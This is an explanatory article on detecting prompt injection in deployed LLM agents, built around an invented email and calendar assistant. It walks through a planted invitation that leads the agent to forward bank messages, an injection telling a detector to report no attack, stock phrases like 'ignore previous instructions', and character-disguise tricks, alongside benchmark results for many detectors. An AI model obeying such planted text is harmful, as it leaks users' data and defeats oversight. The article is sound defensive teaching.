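# Detecting prompt injection with evaluation-built detectors and reporting incidents in deployed LLM applications

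## What prompt injection is and what a detector does

Prompt injection is text that makes an application built on a large language model (LLM) follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Such an application, for example a translation service or an assistant that manages a mailbox, sends the model a text called the prompt and uses the response. The developer usually writes part of the prompt in advance and leaves a gap for outside material, such as a sentence to translate or an email to summarise. An attacker who controls that material can include instructions in it, and the model may follow them. One common defence is a detector, a separate program or model that checks whether a text contains a prompt injection.

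Prompt injection became widely known through a demonstration on 11 September 2022. The data scientist Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions above and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a long warning to the prompt about tricks in the text. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the independent researcher Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", which is still used. Willison (2025) credits an earlier use to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who wrote of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before either use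 of the name.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever the user typed. If the user types a fragment of SQL where a username belongs, the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the query and the username separately and the database engine never interprets the username as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current model architectures.

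In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C contrasts LLMs with databases. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. An LLM processes both in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens so far. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, lists what an application puts into that sequence: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and the output of every tool call, including any web pages and emails. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

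Developers label the parts of a prompt with role tags, special markers that show where the developer's text, the user's text or a tool's text begins. The companies that train chat models try to teach them to give some roles more authority than others. How well this works has to be measured. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation between instructions and data for single-turn models and gives a way to estimate it without access to a model's internal states. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used those internal states. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Since the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

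Then they took user messages from 200 real conversations and put them under the tag for tool text. Across four models, the probe assigned an average probability of 76 to 88% to the user role and at most 20% to the tool role. If the tag alone determined the role, the probe should have reported tool text with near certainty. The models internally represent text that sounds like a user as user text, whatever its tag.

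The measurement also predicts which attacks work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, varying only the framing around the command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. They probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones. The result fits David C's argument from the architecture that the tag shifts the odds somewhat, while the attacker fully controls the wording.

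### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker sends instructions directly to the application. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any tweet mentioning remote work. Twitter users soon got it to repeat its own instructions and post threats to overthrow the president.

In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in content that the application will later read on someone else's behalf, without interacting with the application directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form in February 2023 and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4. The delivery routes it describes include web pages that a search will retrieve, text on a page that human readers can't see, and emails to a mailbox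 that an assistant processes. Microsoft (2025) points out that a plain text file is enough, and that the risk exists wherever an attacker controls part of the model's input.

One of the routes Greshake and colleagues describe has features of both forms. A user copies a snippet containing the attacker's instructions from a web page and pastes it into the chat. The text comes through the user's own input box, but the user is the victim.

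Jailbreaking is a different activity, in which the user tries to get around the rules, typically to get content that the developer or the model's maker has forbidden. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, say that prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. One message can do both. Usage also varies. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, OWASP's list of top risks for LLM applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

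This distinction matters to anyone choosing a detector, because a product sold as protection against "prompt injection" may have been trained mostly on jailbreaks. Microsoft's documentation for its detector, Prompt Shields, distinguishes a "user prompt attack", where the attacker is the user, from a "document attack", where the attacker is a third party. Document attacks are the main worry for an assistant that reads emails from other people. In these attacks, the user has done nothing wrong, and nothing they typed looks suspicious.

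### One injection, step by step

The example used from here on is an email and calendar assistant that handles 20,000 tasks a day. The assistant and all figures about it are invented. It is an agent, meaning that the model can call tools (search the mailbox, look up the calendar, send a message) and decides what to do next after each result. The text a tool returns is called a tool output. Each task produces five tool outputs, so a detector has 100,000 texts to screen each day, 10 of which contain an injection.

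One of the 10 goes like this:

1. A user asks, "What meetings do I have tomorrow?"
2. The model writes a tool call, a request to look up tomorrow's date in the calendar, and the application runs it.
3. The calendar returns three events. An outsider sent one of them as an invitation, and its description contains, below a plausible agenda, a sentence posing as a note from the user. It asks the assistant to forward the latest messages from the user's bank to an outside address. The application appends the whole output to the model's context.
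4. The model produces its next step from everything in the context. If it treats the planted sentence as the user's, it writes two more tool calls, one to find the bank's messages and one to send them.
5. The application runs both with the user's own permissions. The assistant then lists three meetings, correctly.

The attacker in this story has the same limited powers that Liu (2026) describes for this kind of agent in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. The attacker controls part of the data that a tool returns, but cannot change the user's request, the agent or the detector. Liu also sorts attacks by goal. Forwarding the bank's messages is an action goal. An injection can also make the agent carry out an unrelated task, or change how it answers the user's question, for instance by leaving out one of the three meetings.

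The damage an injected sentence can do depends on which tools the assistant has. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. An assistant that could read the calendar but not send anything would still be open to the injection, but the attacker could do little more than spoil its answer.

### Where a detector can sit

A team can place a detector at several points in this sequence. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four: the user input, the tool response, the tool call (the proposed action) and the final output. Each point gives the detector different text to judge.

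At the user input, the detector checks for direct injections, jailbreaks, and attack text that a user has unknowingly pasted in. Here it receives "What meetings do I have tomorrow?", which contains no attack.

The planted sentence first appears in the tool output, where a detector can stop it before the model processes it. Liu calls this the easiest defence to deploy, since it requires no change to the agent or the model. Unlike the model, the detector doesn't have to work out where the text came from, because the application has already identified it as tool output. The detector does have to decide whether the text contains instructions for the assistant, which is hard in a mailbox because ordinary email is full of instructions meant for people, such as "Please send me the signed contract by Friday." Most detectors receive the tool output without the user's request, so they cannot check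 whether anyone asked for what the text demands. Liu also tried general-purpose language models as judges, with both the request and the output in the prompt.

A judge of that kind is itself a language model processing the attacker's words. Willison's 2022 post includes an example, by Marco Buono, in which the injected text has an extra line telling the detector to report that no injection took place, and the detector does so.

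When a detector screens a proposed action, the text it checks is a tool call, such as one to send messages to a particular address. Microsoft applies such controls before the agent invokes the tool, so the call can still be stopped. The check can test whether sending mail to a stranger follows from a question about tomorrow's meetings, without having to recognise the attacker's phrasing. A fixed rule may do this better than a classifier, and David C recommends putting more of the effort into such fixed limits on what the system can do. But if the attacker only wants the assistant to leave a meeting out of its answer, there is no suspicious action to catch.

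A detector that checks the final output runs after the mail has been forwarded. It could still catch a phishing link or a leaked password in the answer, but in the example the answer is a correct list of three meetings.

A product's detector may not cover tool outputs. Microsoft labels both tool-related points as previews, available only for agents. In Foundry, an agent's own set of checks fully replaces the set attached to its underlying model. If a team gives its agent checks only at the user input and the final output, the calendar entry goes unscreened.

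### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. A probability-based filter treats the score as the estimated probability of an injection and blocks the text when the score exceeds a threshold. The usual default among the detectors Liu tested is 0.5. However, the score may not be a reliable estimate of probability. PIGuard, a freely available detector, gave a score of 1.00 to a banking tool's confirmation message that read only "Password updated."

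The terms below recur throughout. The examples all come from the invented assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number a detector gives a text, higher for a likelier injection | The poisoned invitation gets 0.83 |
| Threshold | The score above which the filter blocks | At 0.5 the filter blocks the invitation; at 0.9 it lets it through |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | The share of harmless texts that the detector flags | It flags 50 of 5,000 harmless calendar entries: 1% |
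| True-positive rate (TPR) | The share of injected texts that the detector flags | It flags 8 of the day's 10 injections: 80% |
| Base rate | The share of all screened texts that contain an injection | 10 in 100,000: 0.01% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of attempts, or of attack goals within a stated number of attempts, in which the application does what the attacker wants | 6 of 200 poisoned invitations lead the assistant to forward mail: 3% |
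| Static attack | An attack text fixed in advance | The team replays 60 sentences from a public benchmark, unchanged |
| Adaptive attacker | An attacker who revises the attack in response to the defence until it works or the budget runs out | Someone rewords the invitation after every block, up to 500 times |
| Flaw | A weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has | The assistant can send mail to strangers without asking the user |
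| Incident | An event in which an injection took effect in a deployed application | On Tuesday it sent a stranger the bank's messages |

A TPR is informative only alongside its FPR, because raising the threshold either lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged. Liu therefore reports the TPR at the threshold that gives an FPR of 1%. In an agent, false alarms directly disrupt the user's task, because the application either drops the flagged output or stops to ask a human. Liu counts the task as blocked in both cases. The base rate depends on the traffic and doesn't change with the detector, but it has a large effect on which threshold makes sense.

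TPR and ASR are easy to run together. A text that gets past the detector has not yet succeeded, since the model may ignore it. For attacks that have to pass a detector:

ASR = (1 − TPR) × (share of the missed texts on which the application acts)

If the detector misses 2 injections in 10 and the application acts on half of the missed ones, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. The 0.5 has to be measured on the missed injections. Wording odd enough to get past the detector may also be harder for the model to follow, or it may be more persuasive, and the model's record on injections in general doesn't show which.

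The unit of counting matters just as much. Suppose the 200 invitations in the table were 20 attempts at each of 10 different goals, and the six successes fell on six different goals. The same test then gives an ASR of 3% per attempt and 60% per goal within 20 attempts. The per-goal rate is more relevant when an attacker can send invitations for free.

Even that figure covers only attacks written in advance. Liu also measures detection rates on static attacks from public benchmarks, and calls these rates upper bounds because an adaptive attacker targeting a particular detector would lower them.

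## Building the test set from the application's own traffic

To predict how a detector will behave in its application, a team needs harmless texts to measure the false-positive rate (FPR) and injected texts to measure the true-positive rate (TPR). Public benchmarks offer both, but a detector's score on one kind of text is a poor guide to its score on another. When Liu tested ProtectAI v2, a freely available detector, on texts that contained no attacks, it flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one simulated set of agent tasks and 66.9% in another.

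### Harmless texts in the form the detector sees

The best source of harmless texts is therefore the application itself. The team should record each text at the point where the detector will sit, after the application has finished formatting it. For a calendar lookup, that means the whole record with its field names, brackets and IDs, because a detector can score the event description differently on its own. When Liu removed the field names from one set of tool outputs, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and its TPR barely changed.

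The detector's settings have to match the deployment too. Sheltron, another free detector, accepts a tag for the source of a text. Changing the tag from "other" to "tool result" cut its FPR on one benchmark from 85.6% to 4.4%. Shortening the emails in a test set would also hide failures, because several of the detectors Liu tested process only the first 512 tokens and so miss an attack at the bottom of a long email.

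Real traffic can contain injections, but they are rare. At the hypothetical assistant's base rate of 10 in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 tool outputs contains 0.3 injections on average. The team can run a few detectors over the sample and read the outputs that score high.

Reading customers' mail raises a privacy problem. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one way to handle it, using web pages that a deployed browser agent had read. They removed duplicates and masked personal data. Three language models then judged each page twice, and a page counted as injected if it got at least four of the six votes. That left 58,036 of about 1.09 million pages. Another model replaced names, brands and addresses with invented ones but kept the page layout and the wording of the injection. People checked a random tenth of the results.

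A page became a candidate for this collection only if an existing classifier or one of 25 search patterns flagged it, so the benchmark excludes any attack that both missed. The assistant's team could easily create a similar gap by gathering attacks only from its current detector's alarms, because the test set would then contain no attack that the detector misses.

### Attacks where an outsider could write

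The assistant's own traffic contains too few injections to supply the other half of the test set, so the team has to insert attacks itself, and only where an outsider could. Outsiders control the title and description of an invitation and the subject and body of incoming mail. They do not control the confirmation that a message was sent, because the tool writes it.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment for testing agents, follows this principle. It has 97 user tasks in four settings (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking), and each setting has its own list of attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The placeholders for attacks are in places that third parties could realistically control. Each user task also comes with the correct sequence of tool calls, which shows what the agent will read and so helps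 testers avoid putting an attack in an email the agent never opens.

AgentDojo paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 test cases. Later users of the benchmark count more, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900, so two published AgentDojo scores may come from different sets of cases.

A team that borrows attacks from a benchmark needs to read them before using them. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, examined several popular benchmarks and found bugs, flawed success measures and weak attacks. In one of them, Agent Security Bench, an attack counts as successful whenever the agent calls one of the attacker's tools, even if that tool does something harmless. They also reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo to zero with a simple filter, a language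 model that deletes suspicious text from tool outputs, and took this as a sign that the benchmark is too easy. Debenedetti and colleagues, who created AgentDojo, had warned against treating any fixed set of attacks as sufficient, so a team also needs a separate test for attackers who adapt to its defenses.

Each injected text should have a clean copy, the same email or calendar entry without the attack. Chen and colleagues built 38,675 such pairs of web pages. If the clean and injected texts come from different sources, they may differ in topic, layout or style, and a detector can score well by picking up on those differences.

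### Labelling by replay

Once the attacks are in the mailbox and the calendar, the team needs to know which tool outputs contain one. Searching each output for the attack string can miss attacks, because formatting can change the text. Liu first tried this search on AgentDojo, which formats tool outputs as YAML, a plain-text layout for structured data. YAML breaks long passages into new lines and escapes some characters. A model could still read the attack, but it no longer matched the original string, so the search labelled every output that carried one common attack template as harmless. Each correct detection of a mislabelled attack then counts as a false alarm, which makes good detectors look bad.

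Liu replaced the search with a method called differential replay:

1. Take the correct tool calls that AgentDojo supplies for each of its 97 tasks. Run them in the clean environment, without a language model, and record every output exactly as the agent would receive it. This gave 339 outputs, all harmless because the environment contained no attack.
2. Put one attack template into every injection point and run the same calls again.
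3. Compare each output with the output of the same call in the clean run. Label it injected if the two differ and harmless if they are identical.
4. Repeat with the next template.

Three templates produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs. Liu kept five others as a second test, and they produced 720 injected and 975 harmless outputs. Leaving out the model lets the runs take little compute and keeps them comparable, since a live agent might make different calls on a second run.

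The assistant's team can do the same with a copy of a test mailbox and a list of recorded tool calls. The team first has to freeze the clock and any randomly generated IDs. Otherwise every output will differ between the two runs, and the method will label all of them as injected.

Liu extended the procedure to τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Its tool outputs are in JSON, unlike AgentDojo's. Replaying the correct calls for 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no injection points, so Liu used the product name, reasoning that sellers write it in an online marketplace. Inserting 62 attack instructions from InjecAgent, another group's benchmark, gave 584 injected outputs.

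The third benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers, with attack strings inserted at the start, middle or end. It doesn't simulate an agent. Liu used 1,200 clean texts and 2,435 injected ones.

### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

Liu tested fifteen detectors on these sets, along with two language models used as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each judge classified whether a tool output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. In the table of Liu's results, the FPR columns use each detector's default threshold, and the TPR columns use the threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on the same benchmark. All figures are percentages.

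| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | TPR, AgentDojo | TPR, τ-bench | TPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
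| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
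| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Judge (Qwen) | – | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge (Llama) | – | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA, where it catches 95.1% of injections, but it catches only 2.1% on AgentDojo. A team that chose by BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard. Choosing by a score on agent tasks is safer but can still go wrong, since Prismor catches 72.2% on AgentDojo but only 15.2% on τ-bench.

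Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agree. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For detection, the correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01. Ignoring ties, knowing which of two detectors does better on BIPIA predicts which does better on AgentDojo about as well as a coin toss. The correlation was 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. Neither is statistically significant, although with only fifteen detectors a significance test could easily miss a modest real relationship.

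The rankings by FPR agreed much better across the two agent benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67, which means two detectors would keep their order about five times in six. A team also needs no attacks to measure the FPR. A team short of time should start with this measurement, because a detector that raises too many false alarms on ordinary tool outputs can be ruled out whatever its TPR.

Detection rates also depend on the type of attack. All of AgentDojo's attacker goals are actions, such as sending a file, but BIPIA also includes attacks that ask for an unrelated harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of those, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and every other detector or judge caught at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of the attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's own question. Its prompt was about actions and tasks, and Liu did not try other wordings, so a different prompt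 might have worked better. The assistant's test set should therefore include an invitation that makes it leave out one of tomorrow's meetings as well as one that makes it forward the bank's messages.

The study's detection figures look better than they would in deployment, partly because the attacks are static. Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless texts used to measure the FPR, whereas a deployed filter needs its threshold before it sees the texts it will filter. To avoid this problem, the team can set the threshold on one half of its harmless texts and measure the FPR on the other.

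The AgentDojo set also has fewer distinct harmless outputs than its total of 585 suggests. They come from three passes over the same 195 calls, and a harmless output is by definition identical to its clean version, so there are at most 195 different texts. With a limit of 1%, only one of them can score above the threshold, so a couple of odd outputs can change the result substantially. The Llama judge's TPR of 55.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 26.6 to 75.2%, and Liu attributes this width to a few high-scoring harmless outputs. PIGuard's interval is only 0.0 to 4.4%, so such outputs don't explain why its TPR falls so low on AgentDojo.

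Both agent benchmarks are simulations with tidy data, and Liu chose the injection point in τ-bench. A different injection point, such as customer reviews, might favour other detectors. The study also leaves out closed commercial products. These gaps are one more reason for a team to run the procedure on its own tool outputs.

### Holding out whole sources of attack

If the team trains or tunes a detector, it has to hold back some data for testing. Teams usually mix all the data and set aside a random fifth. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how much this inflates the result. Fomin collected 18 public datasets of harmless texts, injections, jailbreaks and harmful requests, about 105,000 texts in all, and trained probes to tell malicious texts from harmless ones. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random malicious text above a random harmless one.

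With random splits, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then held out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the held-out one, and the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

For a mail assistant, the most informative result comes from the Enron corpus, a large collection of real business emails. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other emails from the corpus, and 17.4% when it included none. The two figures come from different samples of the corpus, but that is very unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap.

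Part of the explanation is that many of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can label a text correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. A classifier trained on the same activations identified the right dataset 89.1% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts explain the whole gap, though. Removing the 14 clearest ones from a related classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

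The assistant's team can apply the idea by splitting attacks by source. It might tune on AgentDojo's templates and keep InjecAgent's instructions for the final test, along with attacks written by a colleague who hasn't seen either. Every paraphrase of an attack has to go in the same set as the original. Fomin's method measures only how well a classifier handles unfamiliar static text, so a small drop in performance isn't evidence that the classifier would withstand someone trying to evade it.

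### Checking what the detector has already seen

A team that uses someone else's detector can sometimes inspect its training data. PIGuard's developers publish theirs, and Liu searched it for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA text, ignoring case and spacing.

PIGuard's training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, which splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. The data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half. Liu's figure of 95.1% uses only the test half, so PIGuard had not memorised those attacks. Its developers had also done nothing improper. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of document, and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails were in the training data. The score therefore shows how PIGuard performs on more BIPIA text.

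Seeing an attack's wording in training did not by itself help PIGuard detect it. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts outside any tool output. When Liu placed all 62 inside τ-bench's product names, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing attacks it had not seen.

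Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, shows the reverse. Liu searched the five sources in its training set that contain injections in documents or tool outputs, and found no attack from AgentDojo, BIPIA or InjecAgent. The training data did share the agent benchmarks' format, with instructions planted in structured tool outputs. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that look like its training inputs. The comparison within PIGuard supports this well, since the form of the text was the same throughout. The wider rule rests on two detectors, because too little has been published about the others to check it. The two Prompt Guard 2 models also caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks, although their documentation mentions no training on agent data.

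A search for exact matches can prove that the test set overlaps with the detector's training data, but it can't rule overlap out because it misses paraphrases. When a vendor won't disclose its training data, the team's own recent tool outputs and newly written attacks are the safest test material.

### Harmless texts that look like attacks

Mailboxes receive some texts that discuss attacks, such as a security newsletter or an IT department warning that quotes a phishing message, but a random sample of calendar entries and emails will contain few of them. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such cases. It has a main corpus of 35,000 prompts and five additional sets for harder conditions, for a total of 40,479 different prompts.

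One of the additional sets contains 1,472 harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of attacks. Shire and Kim picked 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions by filtering for topic, and wrote the other 600 themselves. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they disagreed on only one.

Another set has 405 attacks disguised with digits in place of letters, look-alike characters from other alphabets, or invisible characters inside words. Two more sets change the context, one by using medical, legal, financial and programming texts, and the other by wrapping prompts in JSON, burying them in padding, or putting a line in front that resembles a developer's instruction.

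Shire and Kim trained three detectors on the main corpus and tested four existing ones at their default thresholds. The F1 score in the table, the usual summary measure, combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, attack-like harmless texts | TPR, disguised attacks | FPR, harmless texts in changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
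| Word-frequency model (trained) | 0.966 | 40.9% | 96.5% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT (trained) | 0.983 | 47.0% | 98.8% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa (trained) | 0.988 | 38.3% | 98.7% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 21.6% | 90.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 15.2% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18.0% | 48.4% | 22.2% |

The trained detectors perform very well on the ordinary test but flag around four in ten harmless texts that resemble attacks. Raising the threshold doesn't fix this. In one training run of the DeBERTa detector, 32.1% of these texts scored 0.9 or higher. No threshold brought the FPR on the 872 public texts down to 10% while keeping the F1 score at 0.95. One likely cause can be seen in the word-frequency model, where words such as "disregard", "instructions" and "system" raised the score. A request to explain why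 a phrase containing these words is risky scored 0.717.

The high TPRs on disguised attacks call for some caution, because the first three detectors were trained on data that included the same three kinds of disguise. Prompt Guard 2 did badly on these attacks, but it also missed 63% of the ordinary injections, so the disguises can explain little of its failure.

In the set with changed formats, the harmless texts already resembled attacks. Wrapping them in JSON alone, much as tool outputs are wrapped, brought DeBERTa's FPR to 71.9%. Changing the subject had less uniform effects. DistilBERT rarely raised false alarms on programming texts, but it caught only 43.5% of the injections in them. On legal texts it caught nearly all injections but wrongly flagged 25.4% of the harmless texts, with large differences between training runs. An average over subjects would have hidden both the missed injections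 and the false alarms.

Shire and Kim also tried to reduce false alarms by adding 419 harmless attack-like examples to the training data. DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 texts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 public texts. The new examples resembled the texts written for the benchmark, not the ones from real users. If the assistant's team writes its own tricky emails, trains on some and tests on the rest, it may see a similar drop that doesn't carry over to real emails.

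A better approach is to search the real mailbox for such texts by topic, ignoring any detector's output. The team should report the result separately from the ordinary FPR, since this set deliberately overrepresents them. The percentages in PIDS-Bench apply to single English prompts and are of little use for estimating how often a mail assistant would raise a false alarm.

### How many texts are enough

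Suppose a detector raises no false alarm on the whole set of harmless texts. Its true FPR could still be above zero. If the true FPR is p and the n texts are independent, the probability of no false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

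Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs. The upper bound on its FPR is therefore 3/339, or about 0.9%, and the set is too small to show a lower rate for any detector. At 100,000 texts a day, that rate could still mean almost 900 false alarms daily. To show an FPR below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

One false alarm raises the upper bound on the FPR to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Prompt Guard 2 (86M) flagged two of the 339 outputs, so its FPR could be as high as 1.9%. A team that gets one false alarm in 3,000 texts has shown an FPR below 0.16%, and would have needed about 4,700 texts to show one below 0.1%. The team should choose the number of texts beforehand, because adding texts until the result looks good invalidates the bound.

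The rule assumes that the texts are independent, and tool outputs often aren't. A thousand copies of "Password updated." count as one text. Outputs from the same task also tend to be similar, and AgentDojo's 339 outputs come from only 97 tasks. A cautious team would remove duplicates, draw from many users and days, and check each tool separately. If the 3,000 texts come in equal numbers from five tools, finding no false positives shows an FPR below 0.5% for each tool.

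The same arithmetic applies to missed attacks. Horizon-Labs caught all 584 injected outputs on τ-bench, but those outputs contain only 62 different attacks. Counting attacks gives an upper bound of 4.8% on its miss rate, compared with about 0.5% if every output is counted. The 4.8% bound holds only for attacks resembling InjecAgent's.

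## Choosing an in-house or an external detector

Once a team has a test set, it can compare detectors. It has to choose a detection method and decide whether to build, download or buy the detector. The method limits who can run the detector. For example, a team that uses its model through a vendor's API can't use methods that read that model's internal activity.

### Small classifiers

Many of the free detectors in Liu's comparison, including ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, are small language models that their developers fine-tuned as classifiers. The classifier splits the text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its layers adjust each list in light of the others, so "ignore" in "ignore the noise" ends up with different numbers from "ignore" in "ignore your instructions". A final layer produces one number for "injection", a, and one for "harmless", b, and a standard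 formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

During training, the developer runs labelled texts through the model and adjusts its weights until injections score close to 1 and harmless texts close to 0. This takes thousands of labelled texts, but the finished classifier is fast. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ProtectAI classifier and Prompt Guard 2 each took about 0.05 seconds per text on one data-centre GPU.

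Two products can use the same classifier and behave quite differently. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) compared three open-source packages, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff. They used 11,000 prompt-leak attacks, which try to make an application reveal its developer's instructions, and 1,000 harmless prompts. LLM Guard and Vigil both ran the ProtectAI v2 classifier. LLM Guard, which has a fixed threshold of 0.92, caught 99.9% of the attacks with an FPR of 12.7%. Vigil lets the team set the threshold. At 0.98 it caught 98.6% with an FPR of 5.0%, and at 0.999 it caught 96.8% with an FPR of 1.4%.

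These rates apply to prompts typed by a user. On AgentDojo's tool outputs, the same classifier raised far more false alarms.

### Rules, stored attacks and canary words

Vigil and Rebuff combine several checks, some of which need no trained classifier. The simplest is a list of search patterns for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Vigil's patterns caught 24.8% of the attacks. They missed disguised spellings and any attack that used the word "disobey", which wasn't on the list.

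Another check compares each text with a store of known attacks. An embedding model converts every text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the check raises an alarm if the new text is close enough to a stored one. Vigil's version caught 85.9% of the attacks with an FPR of 1.0%. When Gakh and Bahsi added attacks with digits in place of letters to Rebuff's store, detection of simple attacks disguised this way rose from 71.8% to 99.7%. Adding an example requires no retraining, so a store is a quick way to block repeats of an attack that has already got through.

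A canary word is a random string that the application hides in the developer's instructions. If the string appears in the output, the instructions have leaked. The default canary checks in both packages caught almost nothing. After Gakh and Bahsi added a line telling the model when to reveal the string, Rebuff's check caught between 41% and 94%, depending on the type of attack. A canary word wouldn't help the email and calendar assistant much, because an attacker can get it to forward the bank's messages without leaking any instructions.

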